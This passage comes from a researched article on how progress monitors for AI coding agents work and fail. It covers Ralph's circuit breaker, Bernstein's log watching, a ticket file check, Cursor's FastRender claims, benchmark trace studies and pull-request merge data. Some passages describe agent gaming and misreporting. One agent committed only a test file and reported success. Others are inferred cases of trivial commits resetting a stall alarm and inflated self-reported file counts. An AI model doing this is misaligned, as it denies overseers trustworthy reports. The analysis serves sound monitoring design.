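Ralph's rules on repeated errors and shrinking output might still catch agent B, but nothing would stop Ralph from pausing agent A. This is a serious problem for a program that people leave running unattended. With ten-minute iterations, A would work for half an hour, wait for half an hour, and then have to continue without its earlier context. A developer who kept only the runs that were never paused would also be selecting against agents that commit regularly.

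Several of Ralph's other signals have failed for similarly mundane reasons. According to its release notes, the program counted a date in square brackets as a checkbox in the task list and mistook timeouts for the provider's usage limit. In an earlier version, runs with a certain output format ended after exactly five iterations. A program can measure the wrong thing even when its developer has chosen a sensible signal.

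### Two repairs and what they count

Release 0.11.4 contains the first fix, which counts Git commits made during an iteration as progress. The release notes are undated, but the release probably came before enlego's pull request of 17 February 2026. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and that pull request is number 181, while the highest number among the fixes in 0.11.4 is 151.

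The pull request concerns the part of Ralph that reads Claude Code's output in JSON, the structured text format set in Ralph's sample configuration. Perhaps enlego still found the fault because the earlier repair missed that part, or because enlego was working from an older copy.

The pull request proposes that Ralph recognise committed work there too, and that it read the number of tasks completed and the number of files modified from the agent's status block, where it already reads EXIT_SIGNAL. A reviewer objected to the proposal's fixed 20-minute window for finding commits. Any fixed window is a problem because users can set an iteration's time limit anywhere from 1 to 120 minutes. If Ralph looked back 20 minutes at the end of each five-minute iteration, it could count a single commit as progress about four times. At the end of an hour-long iteration, it would miss a commit from the first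 half hour. The pull request was still open in mid-March, and the release notes for 0.11.5 don't list it among the fixes.

Comparing the project with the commit that was current when the iteration began would avoid relying on the clock. The comparison would include both committed and uncommitted work, and also recording the state of the files at the start would make it possible to exclude edits left over from an earlier iteration. An agent that spent three iterations only reading would still trigger the alarm.

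Counting any commit as progress also makes the alarm easy to reset. An agent that committed one altered comment every third iteration would never reach three iterations without progress. This is an inference from the rule, and no report describes it happening in Ralph. The agent may well have the information it would need, because the context that the loop gives a continuing session includes the state of the circuit breaker, according to *fix(loop): guard bare function calls against set -e script termination*, a pull request to Ralph (timothy-20, 2026).

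Trivial changes reach later stages of other agent loops. CleverThis' *chore(agents): improve ca-subtask-loop* describes a pull request whose diff was a single comment line naming the issue the agent was supposed to fix. The pull request passed all five automated checks and then went through eight code reviews, all of which noted that the implementation was missing. The report doesn't establish that the agent was trying to satisfy a progress rule, but Ralph would have counted the same one-line change as progress once it was committed.

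The second repair has a different weakness. Ralph observes the files itself when it runs git diff, but the number of modified files in the status block is reported by the agent. An agent that was stuck but reported three modified files could keep the loop going, though this is again an inference. The reliability of such reports is a separate empirical question, but a stall detector that depends on them is weakest when the agent is wrong about its own situation.

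Whether a repair works can depend on the setup. In Ralph's cloud mode, Claude Code works on a rented machine, and Ralph copies the changed files back after each iteration but not the Git history. The agent's commits therefore arrive on the user's computer as uncommitted changes. A check there for new commits would find none, while a check for uncommitted changes could keep finding the same ones for the rest of the run. The documentation describes the copying but doesn't report either error.

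### Log growth as a sign of life

Bernstein, a program that starts and supervises command-line agents, tracks their progress without using Git. Its *ProgressWatch* watches the file in which an agent's session is logged. According to the documentation, it counts the agent as making progress if the file grows or its modification time moves forward. The main loop checks for changes every 30 seconds by default. It records a stall after 120 seconds without a change, and after 300 seconds ProgressWatch recommends killing the agent's process.

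This design would not have halted Ralph's committing agents, because each commit would normally leave an entry in the log. It also allows an agent to read for an hour without editing anything. It is a fairly sensible test of whether a process has frozen, and it uses few resources.

Log growth is much weaker as a test of progress. An agent that keeps repeating the same failing command adds to the log every time, so ProgressWatch never flags it. Log entries about being stuck also make the agent look healthier.

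Long, silent commands could cause the opposite error. If an agent's log records a command only when it finishes, ProgressWatch can't distinguish a six-minute build from a frozen process, and the main loop would kill the agent a minute before the build finished. The documentation doesn't report such a case, and an agent that writes regular updates during a build wouldn't be killed. A user can also raise the limit, but frozen processes then take longer to detect.

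A wrong log path has the same effect, because ProgressWatch treats a missing log as one that isn't growing. That is reasonable while an agent is starting up, but with the wrong path, a working agent will look stalled from the beginning. So far, the documentation lists log watching only for Claude Code. For other agents, Bernstein falls back on detecting when the process exits, so it gives no warning if the process hangs.

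### A check on the files named in the ticket

A count of changed files doesn't show which files changed. The developer Takayuki Kawazoe tried to correct this in a system that gives tickets (written work requests) to Claude Code. In *I shipped a regex to catch AI agents committing only half the work*, Kawazoe describes an agent that committed a test file without the code it was supposed to test, and reported success. The pull request passed its automated checks, and someone noticed the missing code only by looking at the diff before merging.

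Kawazoe's check searched the ticket for file names and compared them with the files in the agent's diff. If the ticket named a file that the agent hadn't changed, the system stopped the run before the slower tests began. Early on, the check caught an agent that had written only the test file when the ticket also named the implementation file.

The trouble came from the tickets and from the ways the program collected its data:

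- About half of the tickets described a desired result and named no files, so the system skipped the check.
- Some tickets named a file as background reading. The agent correctly left it alone, and the check failed the run.
- When no list of changed files was available, the program searched the agent's printed output. The system shortened long outputs, sometimes in the middle of a file name, and the check then failed a complete diff.
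- In one kind of run, the agent correctly found that the work was already done. Installing the project's dependencies had rewritten a list of package versions, which the system committed automatically. The check then failed the run because the commit didn't include the file named in the ticket.

Kawazoe added a rule for each problem. The program excluded background files by ignoring sections with titles such as "References" and "Notes", in English and Japanese, but this failed when people wrote tickets with new section titles. Kawazoe asked the agent to print a list of modified files at the end to avoid the shortened output, but an agent that ran out of time never printed it. The program also began to accept a marker from the agent for work that was already done, even though the check existed because Kawazoe didn't trust the agent's account.

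The check could also miss unfinished work on tickets that did name files, because a pointless edit to every named file would pass. Kawazoe removed the check after half a year, in a change that deleted 742 lines, added 39 and dropped about 280 tests.

The automatically committed package list matters for Ralph too, because the commit appeared without any progress on the ticket, and a rule that counts every commit would have accepted it. Kawazoe also suggests judging an agent's self-reported marker by what happens if the marker is wrong. If the file count in Ralph's status block is wrong, a run may continue when it should have stopped, which the circuit breaker is meant to prevent.

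Kawazoe's system kept its existing step, which runs commands attached to the ticket, such as tests or type checks. If they fail, the agent gets the end of the output and tries to fix the work. Kawazoe argues that these commands catch everything the file check could catch, and more. For example, an agent that omits the implementation will fail a test that uses it.

That holds only if the commands test the requested change. The checks on Kawazoe's original half-finished pull request passed, as did all five checks on the one-line comment at CleverThis. The CleverThis team responded by inspecting the diff before the testing stage, the opposite of what Kawazoe did. Both decisions make sense. General tests can pass after an empty change because the project already passed them before it. A ticket's own tests are more informative if they fail at the start and pass at the end, and running them once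 before the agent begins is a simple way to check that they fail at the start.

Kawazoe doesn't say how many half-finished changes the file check caught or how many good runs it stopped. The account is good evidence that these errors occurred in one system and took effort to repair, but it doesn't support the more general claim that such checks produce false confidence and false alarms about equally often.

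### A browser described by its size

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described an experiment in which hundreds of agents built a web browser called FastRender. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported that the agents worked for close to a week and wrote "over 1 million lines of code across 1,000 files". It added that new agents could still make meaningful progress despite the size of the code.

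The post describes several other experiments in the same way. For a copy of Excel, it gives 12,000 commits and 1.6 million lines of code. Its account of a video-rendering project is more informative, because Cursor reports that the new version ran 25 times faster, and speed can be measured regardless of how much code was written.

Cursor did have a monitor meant to judge the result. A judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete, according to Willison (2026) in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, also made the fairly modest claim that the browser "kind of works", in a post that had over 6 million views by 23 January, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

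On 16 January, emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) objected that Cursor's post provided no working commit, build instructions or reproducible demonstration, and reported that trying to compile the code showed it was far from working. A program that doesn't compile can't display a page, however many lines it has. The forum commenter nindalf also reported that the code didn't compile, and disputed Truell's description of the rendering engine as "from-scratch". The project's dependencies included existing libraries for reading HTML and CSS and for running JavaScript.

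Better evidence for Cursor's side appeared a few days later. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reposts Willison's description of a copy of the browser displaying Google's homepage. The page looked mostly correct, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus icon floated near one of them, and the browser's tab had a garbled name. This fits Truell's "kind of works" rather well. It doesn't refute the earlier reports that the code failed to compile, because the code was changing and emsh.cat's complaint was about particular commits.

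Willison later interviewed Wilson Lin, who ran the experiment at Cursor. Lin said that the company never intended FastRender to be usable or production software, and wanted to observe how the agents behaved. The experiment could therefore have succeeded as research without producing a good browser. But the number of lines doesn't establish either kind of success, since agents can write a million lines while coordinating badly.

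Even the reported size of the project varies. Cursor's post gives over 1 million lines, Willison about 1.6 million, and Truell, in the announcement that nindalf quotes, more than 3 million. Such totals depend on the date and on whether the count includes tests, generated files or copied libraries. A threefold difference would be a serious problem in a measure of finished work.

Software Improvement Group, a company that sells code analysis, also counted more than 3 million lines. Its analysis, *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), equates this to roughly 110 person-years of programming but gives the code a maintainability score of 1.3 out of 5, in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees. The low score doesn't prove that the browser fails, but it suggests that much of the code could make the next improvement harder, so the large line count may partly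 measure a burden on future work.

Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) describes an informal comparison with FastRender. A developer called embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity around FastRender, spent three days directing a single agent to build a browser. Its 20,000 lines of code display HTML and CSS without outside Rust libraries, although the browser uses the operating system's own software for images and text. By Willison's figures, FastRender was 80 times as large.

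The two projects had different aims, so this doesn't show that the smaller browser was better or that one agent works better than hundreds. Settling that would require running both browsers on the same pages. Browser developers have public conformance suites, which are large sets of tests for how a browser should behave. The share of those tests that FastRender passed would have been far more informative than the length of its code.

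## What recorded benchmark runs show about edits, steps and files

The accounts of FastRender gave a line count but no outcome to compare it with, which a suite of conformance tests would have supplied. Benchmarks for coding agents give every agent the same tasks and test each result, so researchers can compare counts of edits, steps and files from thousands of recorded runs with verified outcomes.

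Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and a copy of the code from before the fix. A run counts as resolved if the agent's changes make the relevant failing tests pass without breaking tests that passed before. These tests sometimes accept an incomplete repair. Each task also has a reference patch, the change that the project's developers made.

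### Labelling what an agent did

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) recorded 2,500 runs, in which five combinations of harness and model each attempted the 500 tasks once. Its analysis program, TraceProbe, translates the different logs into nine types of action: reading a file, writing a file, searching, running a command, planning, navigating, fetching, starting a sub-agent and reasoning.

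TraceProbe then uses fixed rules to label the effect of each action. It labels a write "survived" if it is still there at the end of the run and "reverted" if a later write to the same file replaces it. Reading or searching a file is labeled "justified" if the reference patch changes that file and "off-anchor" if it doesn't. Test commands also count as justified. Other labels cover failed actions, reasoning and bookkeeping such as updating a plan.

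Shu and colleagues point out that the labels describe what happened, not whether it was right. A rough draft counts as reverted if the agent later improves it, and an unnoticed mistake counts as surviving. Even so, separating surviving writes from the rest seems to help.

| Harness and model | Tasks resolved | Median steps | Surviving writes, median share of actions | Failed or reverted, median share of actions |
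|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 24 | 36.2% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 27 | 27.6% | 7% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 71.6% | 33 | 26.1% | 12% |
| OpenCode, Opus 4.6 | 71.4% | 17 | 23.1% | 8% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 14 | 16.7% | 20% |

Ranking the five combinations by their share of surviving writes gives the same order as ranking them by success rate, while ranking them by number of steps does not. This is only a hint, because there are just five combinations, two of them differ by a single resolved task, and one of several measures could match by luck. A live monitor also can't use this measure as it stands, because whether an edit survives is known only once the run is over.

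### Reaching the right file

TraceProbe records when a run first reaches each of five milestones. Four of them depend on knowing which files the reference patch changes.

| Milestone | Share of tasks on which agents reached it, lowest to highest of the five combinations |
|---|---|
| M1: reads a file that the reference patch changes | 97.8–99.8% |
| M2: writes to such a file | 91.8–95.8% |
| M3: has written to all such files | 82.2–86.2% |
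| M4: gets a passing result from a test or similar check | 1.4–4.4% |
| M5: takes a justified action | 99.8–100% |

The fourth row is odd because the agents resolved most of the tasks. Either their own test commands rarely passed in these working directories, or TraceProbe's rules missed the ones that passed.

The second row shows that editing a correct file is weak evidence of success. With GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, the agent edited a correct file on 91.8% of tasks and resolved 64.2%. Even if every resolved run included such an edit, that leaves 27.6% of tasks on which the agent edited a correct file and failed. It failed on 35.8% of all tasks, so at least 77% of its failures included an edit to a correct file. The same calculation gives at least 77% for each of the other four combinations. Even with an exact list of the correct files, a monitor that checked only whether the agent had edited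 one would miss most failing runs.

Comparing the files used in a failed run with those used in a successful run of the same task doesn't help much either. TraceProbe lines up the two sequences of actions and checks whether the failed run searched, read or changed a different part of the project. For GPT-5.4 in Codex and OpenCode, the files differed noticeably in 95.0% of comparisons between a failed and a resolved run, but also in 93.0% of a broader set of comparisons between the two harnesses that wasn't limited to failures. For Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and OpenCode, the figures were 38.5% and 18.6%. A difference in files was therefore more informative for Opus, but most failed runs used much the same files as the successful ones.

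Shu and colleagues therefore also compare functions, the named blocks of code within a file. TraceProbe finds the function around each changed block and checks whether the failed run changed the same functions as the resolved run. Depending on the pair of agents, the functions differed in 17.0% to 52.4% of the comparisons where it could identify them. This separates failures in the wrong file from those in the right file but the wrong function, and from those in the right function with the wrong code. A file count can't distinguish these. The first difference in functions typically appeared about 20 steps before the failed run ended, which would leave time to intervene if a monitor had a successful run of the same task for comparison.

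Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, measured the same problem in 16,758 runs of seven models in three harnesses. They calculate two scores for the functions an agent edits:

recall = correct functions edited / functions in the reference patch

precision = correct functions edited / all functions edited

If the reference patch changes two functions and the agent edits five, including those two, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.4. Kim and colleagues calculate similar scores for the files an agent opens and the functions it reads, and assign each failure to the earliest stage with recall below 0.5. In the remaining failures, recall is at least 0.5 at every stage, so the agent found and edited much of the right code but still produced a wrong repair. These made up 61% to 69% of the five stronger models' failures on SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent and OpenHands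 harnesses.

The result depends on how hard the right code is to find. On PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in four programming languages, the same group contained only 21% to 33% of these models' failures in SWE-agent. Most of the other failures happened earlier, when the agent didn't open the right files or missed the relevant functions. Finding the right file is therefore better evidence of progress in an unfamiliar, multilingual project than in the Python projects of SWE-bench Verified, where nearly every agent finds it.

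Small repairs can also be hard. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents and found 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though each reference patch changed at most ten lines of one file. Human annotators estimated that each task would take less than an hour. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten.

One of these tasks concerns matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution internally, and when someone saves the figure, it stores the doubled number. Each cycle of saving and reloading doubles the number again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The fix is three lines long and stores the original number instead. An agent has to understand how the display code and the saving code interact to find this fix, and editing more files wouldn't help.

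### Edits that come to nothing

Kim and colleagues examined 914 failures in which SWE-agent had edited the right functions. In 266 of them (29.1%), the agent tried to edit a correct file at least three times and none of those edits remained in the final diff. They call this "Confused Thrashing". A running count of edits would show steady activity in such a run even though the count of surviving changes to that file would be zero.

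In another 97 failed runs (10.6%), the agent wrote something close to the reference patch and then overwrote or broke it. "Close" here means that more than half of the tokens match, which doesn't guarantee that the edit worked. But in five runs the edit was identical to the reference patch, and all five edits passed the full set of tests when Kim and colleagues resubmitted them. At that point V, the chance of finishing correctly, was as high as it could be, and further edits could only do harm. An edit counter would still have recorded progress throughout. These five runs show that this happens, but they are well under 1% of the failures.

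Kim and colleagues call the two patterns together coherence collapse. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a summary from DAPLab at Columbia University, describes its subject as the gap between local progress and final success. Thrashing was more common in longer runs, but the loss of a nearly correct edit wasn't. This suggests that an overfull context isn't the whole explanation, and that a cap on steps would do little to protect good edits.

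It would be a mistake to raise an alarm whenever an agent makes three edits and none survive. Kim and colleagues applied this category only to failed runs, so they don't show how often successful agents also discard three edits, and rewriting a bad first attempt is ordinary programming. They also chose their thresholds after looking at 50 runs, although a second author who independently labelled 100 failures agreed on the main categories 90% of the time.

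Unlike that classification, He, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ProcCtrlBench*, cover both successful and failed runs. They had two reviewers look for process defects in each of 200 cases from three benchmarks, with a third to settle disagreements. Three of their defects describe activity that leads nowhere:

- A duplicate step repeats a very similar tool call although nothing relevant has changed.
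- A dead step produces a result that the agent never uses.
- A long chain keeps getting longer without the agent consolidating what it has achieved.

The definitions avoid some of the false reports of stalls that simple rules produce. For example, rerunning the same tests after an edit isn't a duplicate step under these definitions, but Roitman's rule for identical tool calls would count it as a repetition. The reviewers agreed reasonably well on all three defects, and automatic detectors found them with precision and recall of about 80% or more.

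Of the 11 defects that He and colleagues studied, long chains and dead steps correlated most strongly with failure. Their definitions partly account for this. A long chain is a run that is both long and making no progress, so its correlation with failure doesn't show that length alone is a bad sign. A dead step is also easier to recognise afterwards, because an agent may use a result ten steps after obtaining it.

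### What ten steps without an edit indicate

TraceProbe's most reliable warning sign is the search loop, defined as at least ten consecutive reads or searches with no file write or test in between. Many stall detectors use a similar rule, which requires an agent to change a file within some number of steps. The agents in the sample could continue after their search loops, so the records include how those runs ended.

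Search loops occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of resolved ones. The first figure is the chance that a failed run contains a loop, not the chance that a run with a loop will fail. A monitor needs the latter, which also depends on the share of all runs that fail. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) similarly warns that, in its own charts, the share of resolved runs that fall in a range isn't the chance of resolving a task in that range.

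The average resolve rate across the five combinations was 72.6%, so 27.4% of runs failed. Bayes' rule then gives

P(failure | loop) = (0.561 × 0.274) / (0.561 × 0.274 + 0.411 × 0.726) = 0.34.

The table shows the same calculation as approximate numbers of runs.

| | Resolved | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a search loop | 746 | 384 | 34% |
| Without one | 1,069 | 301 | 22% |
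| All runs | 1,815 | 685 | 27% |

A search loop should therefore raise the estimated chance of failure from about 27% to about 34%. That might justify a closer look at the run, but it is a poor reason to stop it. A monitor that halted every run with a search loop would have stopped 1,130 runs, 746 of which went on to succeed. It would also have missed 301 of the 685 failures.

Restarting the halted runs probably wouldn't make up the loss. Runs with a loop succeeded 66% of the time, not far below the average of 72.6%, and their tasks were harder than average.

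Task difficulty explains a good part of the signal. The benchmark's annotators had estimated how long a person would need for each repair.

| Estimated human time | Runs that failed | Runs with a search loop |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 15% | 34.2% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 31% | 49.5% |
| Over 1 hour | 60% | 67.6% |

If loops depended only on these three levels of difficulty, they would still appear in about 50% of failed runs and 43% of resolved ones, because failed runs are more often on hard tasks. Difficulty therefore accounts for roughly 6 points of the actual 15-point difference, and a finer measure of it might account for more. A task that would take a person over an hour is also a much stronger warning of failure than a search loop, since 60% of runs on such tasks failed.

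Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that gathered context before editing, and that spent more of their effort on checking, succeeded more often, which is a reason not to conclude that agents should read less. Ten reads in a row may mean that an agent is lost or that it is being careful, and the count is the same in both cases.

### Longer runs and harder tasks

Failed runs tend to have more steps than successful ones, but the ranges overlap heavily in all five of Shu and colleagues' combinations. On one task, Claude Code reached a working repair in 10 steps and OpenCode in 49. Runs with similar step counts can also end differently. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that used the same harness on a one-line repair in Django, a web framework. One took 37 steps, made a single edit and succeeded, while the other took 36 steps, caused 28 syntax errors while editing and failed.

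Treating longer runs as a sign of failure may even get the relationship backwards. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones when they compared each agent's runs across all tasks, but shorter when they compared different agents on the same task. An invented example with 20 runs on two tasks shows how both results can be true.

| Task | Successful runs | Their average steps | Failed runs | Their average steps |
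|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 20 | 1 | 16 |
| Hard | 2 | 50 | 8 | 44 |
| Both | 11 | 25.5 | 9 | 40.9 |

On each task, successful runs are longer than failed ones. When the two tasks are combined, failed runs are longer, because most of them are attempts at the hard task, which takes more steps whether or not the run succeeds. A monitor trained on the combined figures to stop long runs would stop the more thorough attempts at hard tasks.

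The reversed relationship may also mislead, because comparing different agents on one task removes the effect of difficulty but introduces differences between the agents. A stronger model may take more steps and also write better code, without the extra steps causing its success. The safest reading is that step counts are of little use for judging success unless one knows both the agent and the task.

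Counts of changed files have the same problem. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) reports that agents succeeded most often when they edited few files, and less often as the number rose. The decline was steeper for older models. The problems with few edited files may have been those whose cause was easy to pinpoint. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) supports that explanation, because it measures the size of the correct solution instead of the agent's activity. Twelve agent configurations each attempted 239 tasks three times. The reference solutions had a median of 11 files for the 61 tasks that no configuration solved, against 7 for the other tasks. Bigger tasks need more files and are harder, so the number of files an agent touches can correlate with failure even if every edit was necessary.

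The order of edits may be more informative than their number. Oderinwale compared SWE-agent with Agentless, a system that finds the fault, patches it and checks the patch in a fixed sequence, and found that SWE-agent was more than twice as likely to make five or more edits in a row when it failed as when it succeeded. Five edits without a test in between suggest that an agent is guessing, although an agent writing five parts of a large feature would produce the same pattern.

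Large features are rare in these benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found that the average reference patch in SWE-bench Verified changes 1.4 files and 2.1 functions, so an agent that edits ten files has usually strayed from the task. Pull requests in real projects vary far more in size. In a migration that requires changes to 200 files, for example, an agent that has edited ten is still near the beginning.

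### Signs that change direction

Shu and colleagues tested whether their warning signs held on a harder benchmark by applying the same rules and thresholds to 1,330 runs on SWE-Bench Pro. The table compares how each sign was linked with the outcome. Values below 1 mean the sign was more common in failed runs, and values above 1 mean it was more common in successful ones.

| Sign | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
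|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Reading the same file three times within ten actions | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cycles of reading a file and making failed or reverted edits to it | 0.55 | 1.34 |
| Repeating the same search within ten actions | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Claiming completion without a passing test after the last edit | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| No test near the end of the run | 1.23 | 0.85 |

The last four signs reverse direction between the two benchmarks. The third, a measure of churn, seems a good reason to suspect failure on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that showed this churn succeeded somewhat more often, perhaps because harder repairs take more attempts. Chance may also have contributed, since the sign appeared in only about 64 runs there, fewer than 5% of the total.

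The search loop's association has the same direction on both benchmarks, but the loop is much more common on SWE-Bench Pro, the harder one. It occurs in 65.0% of runs there, compared with 45.2% on SWE-bench Verified, so a stopping rule based on the loop would halt about two-thirds of SWE-Bench Pro runs.

Some warning signs depend mainly on the harness. Claude Code and OpenCode had similar success rates with Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, but the rereading alarm went off in 43.6% of OpenCode's runs and 16.9% of Claude Code's. The alarm for making many edits without a written plan went off in 49.6% of Claude Code's runs and 0.4% of OpenCode's. A team that set its thresholds on one harness and then switched to the other could see its alarm rates change a lot even if the quality of the work stayed the same.

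### The same success rate with different amounts of work

Badertdinov and Golubev found that agents with nearly equal success rates work very differently, using a collection of 143,209 runs on SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from more recent GitHub tasks. They found a difference in each of 60 pairs, but any two batches of runs differ a little. To check whether this could explain their finding, they randomly split each agent's own runs into halves 100 times and compared the halves as if they came from two agents.

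| Measures that differ reliably, out of six | Two halves of one agent's runs | Two agents with similar success rates |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

Differences on three or more measures are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. But the agents in each pair match only on overall success rate, so they may have solved different tasks. Three selected tasks avoid this problem because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved them in all five attempts with the same harness. On one of these tasks, Opus averaged 67.2 actions and Sol averaged 11.6.

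Part of the gap comes from how much counts as one action. On that task, Sol printed up to 800 lines of a file with one command, while Opus limited a search to 20 lines of output and used many more commands. A dashboard that counts actions would show nearly six times as many for Opus.

The amount of reasoning a user asks for also changes the counts. When Opus 4.8 in Claude Code was switched from the lowest effort setting to the highest, the average number of file changes per run rose from 5.4 to 8.3, and the number of exploration and reading actions rose from 14.4 to 27.1. Test runs rose only from 4.7 to 5.4, which could be noise. A manager tracking file changes would see them rise by about half after someone changed one setting, whether or not the agent solved more tasks.

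Badertdinov and Golubev argue that the extra actions weren't concentrated in unproductive repetition, because the "unproductive tail", the number of actions after the agent's last productive one, hardly changed. But they count an action as productive if it is a passing test or a write to a non-test file that produces no observed error. In the billing example, the 900-line rewrite that broke the PDF export would count as productive. An agent that reread its finished repair several times before submitting it would add to the unproductive tail. Since writing files counts as progress under this measure, it can't show that the extra writing was worthwhile.

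File changes can be hard to recognise because agents don't always use the harness's editing tool, and may instead write a small Python script that alters the file. In a generic harness, GPT-5.5 made 0.5% of its recognised edits with the editing tool and 69.0% with Python scripts, so a monitor that counted calls to the editing tool would miss almost all of them. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its edits with the tool.

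Badertdinov and Golubev's program reads the commands to work out what each one did. They checked it on 500 actions, using an answer as the reference when at least five of six language models agreed on it. The program matched the reference 82.4% of the time on the general type of action, but only 68.8% of the time on the kind of file change, such as creating, editing or deleting. The sample deliberately included many unusual actions, so the program may do better on typical runs, but its counts of file changes are approximate. Comparing the project's files before and after each step would avoid interpreting the commands.

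### Relevance without a reference patch

Several of these analyses depend on having the correct patch. TraceProbe can label a file relevant because the developers' own repair changed it, and Kim and colleagues can recognise an agent's nearly correct edit because they have the correct one. A monitor of real work has no such patch, because producing it is the agent's task.

A reference patch isn't a perfect guide either. An agent may fix the fault in a different place, which would count against it, though this seems uncommon on easier tasks. Among 350 tasks that at least two models solved, Kim and colleagues found that the successful repairs changed exactly the same functions 93.7% of the time. The patch is a worse guide to what an agent should read, because an agent often has to read the code that calls a faulty function even if the repair doesn't change that code. When Kim and colleagues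 added direct callers and callees to the reference, it grew from one file to about 12 on average, and the typical share of relevant files that agents opened fell from 76% to 29%. The result therefore depends heavily on which files the researcher counts as relevant.

For runs without a reference patch, TraceProbe can infer relevance from the files whose edits survive and from the links between tests and code. This is partly circular, because a wrong file counts as relevant if the agent edits it and leaves the edit in place.

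Kim and colleagues tried another substitute, agreement between models. They treated a file as relevant if at least three of six other models had opened it when attempting the same task, and told GPT-5 so whenever it viewed such a file. The reference patch changed about half of these files. GPT-5's success rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0%, with 39 tasks gained and 24 lost, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Using the reference patch itself to confirm the right files raised the rate by only 4.6 points. Measuring agreement also requires several other models to attempt the task first, which would take far more computation than counting files.

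## What larger changes mean in real repositories and companies

Real projects have no reference patch to compare a change against, so the closest thing to a verified outcome is the maintainers' decision to accept or reject it. GitHub's public record contains tens of thousands of these decisions about agents' work, and some companies have given researchers access to their own records.

### What a merge certifies

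A pull request asks a project's maintainers to add a set of commits to the main code. Automated checks usually build the program and run its tests. Reviewers may comment or ask for changes, and the author may respond with further commits. Eventually someone merges the request or closes it without merging, or it stays open with no further activity.

A merged pull request is better evidence of progress than a large diff because someone other than the agent could have refused it, but it doesn't show that anyone read the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in GitHub projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use received a formal review from a human other than the author. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. This gap disappears when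 the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few people who submit many pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI closed without any explicit review.

A merge also doesn't show that the agent's own version was good enough. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li et al., 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, but only 54.9% of the merged ones went in without further changes. So about 46% of all the requests were merged as first submitted, compared with 53% of human requests from the same projects.

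Merged code can also be removed soon afterwards. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) tracked new functions and classes in pull requests by agents and people. By the time the records ended, later commits had removed 7.33% of the agents' additions, after a median of 3 days, and 4.10% of the people's, after a median of 34 days. Some of these removals were probably part of ordinary work in progress, because agents did more of the documentation and test writing, which changes often.

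A failure to merge is just as hard to interpret. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 unmerged pull requests from five agents and looked for the reason each wasn't merged. No human had engaged meaningfully with 228 of them, and another 142 duplicated existing work. Builds or tests failed in 99. Reviewers found the implementation incorrect or incomplete in only 34. Because some changes are never reviewed, a merge rate leaves out some good ones and includes some bad ones.

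### Larger requests and the odds of merging

Ehsani and colleagues used the same collection of 33,596 agent pull requests as Pham and Ghaleb, drawn from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the merge rates describe agents that are now well over a year old. The relationship between size and merging may still hold for newer agents, but that isn't a safe assumption.

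Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged requests tended to be larger and to touch more files. Their measure is Cliff's delta. Pick one merged and one unmerged request at random, and

δ = P(the merged one is larger) − P(the merged one is smaller).

A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to be larger, and −1 means that every merged request is smaller than every unmerged one. Delta was −0.17 for lines changed, −0.10 for files changed and −0.24 for failed automated checks. Given one merged and one unmerged request, guessing that the smaller one was merged would be right about 59% of the time by lines and 55% by files, counting ties as half right, which is only slightly better than chance. Still, merged requests tended to be smaller, so a dashboard that treats more lines or files as more progress would have the direction wrong.

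Pham and Ghaleb reached a different conclusion about files. They used logistic regression, which models the chance *p* of a merge as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃,

where the *x* values here are the numbers of commits, files and directories. Each extra commit multiplies the odds of a merge, p / (1 − p), by e to the power b₁, which came to 0.95. The numbers of files and directories had no significant association with merging.

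A 5% drop in the odds of merging is smaller than a drop of 5 percentage points in the merge rate. At the overall merge rate of 76.8%, the odds are 3.31 to 1. One more commit lowers them to 3.14 to 1, a merge rate of 75.9%. Ten more commits would lower the rate noticeably, to about 66%, but the median agent request had only one commit.

### How one dataset gave two answers

The disagreement about files is smaller than it looks. Ehsani and colleagues also ran a regression, in which each extra file lowers the odds of a merge by about 0.1%.

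| | Ehsani and colleagues | Pham and Ghaleb |
|---|---|---|
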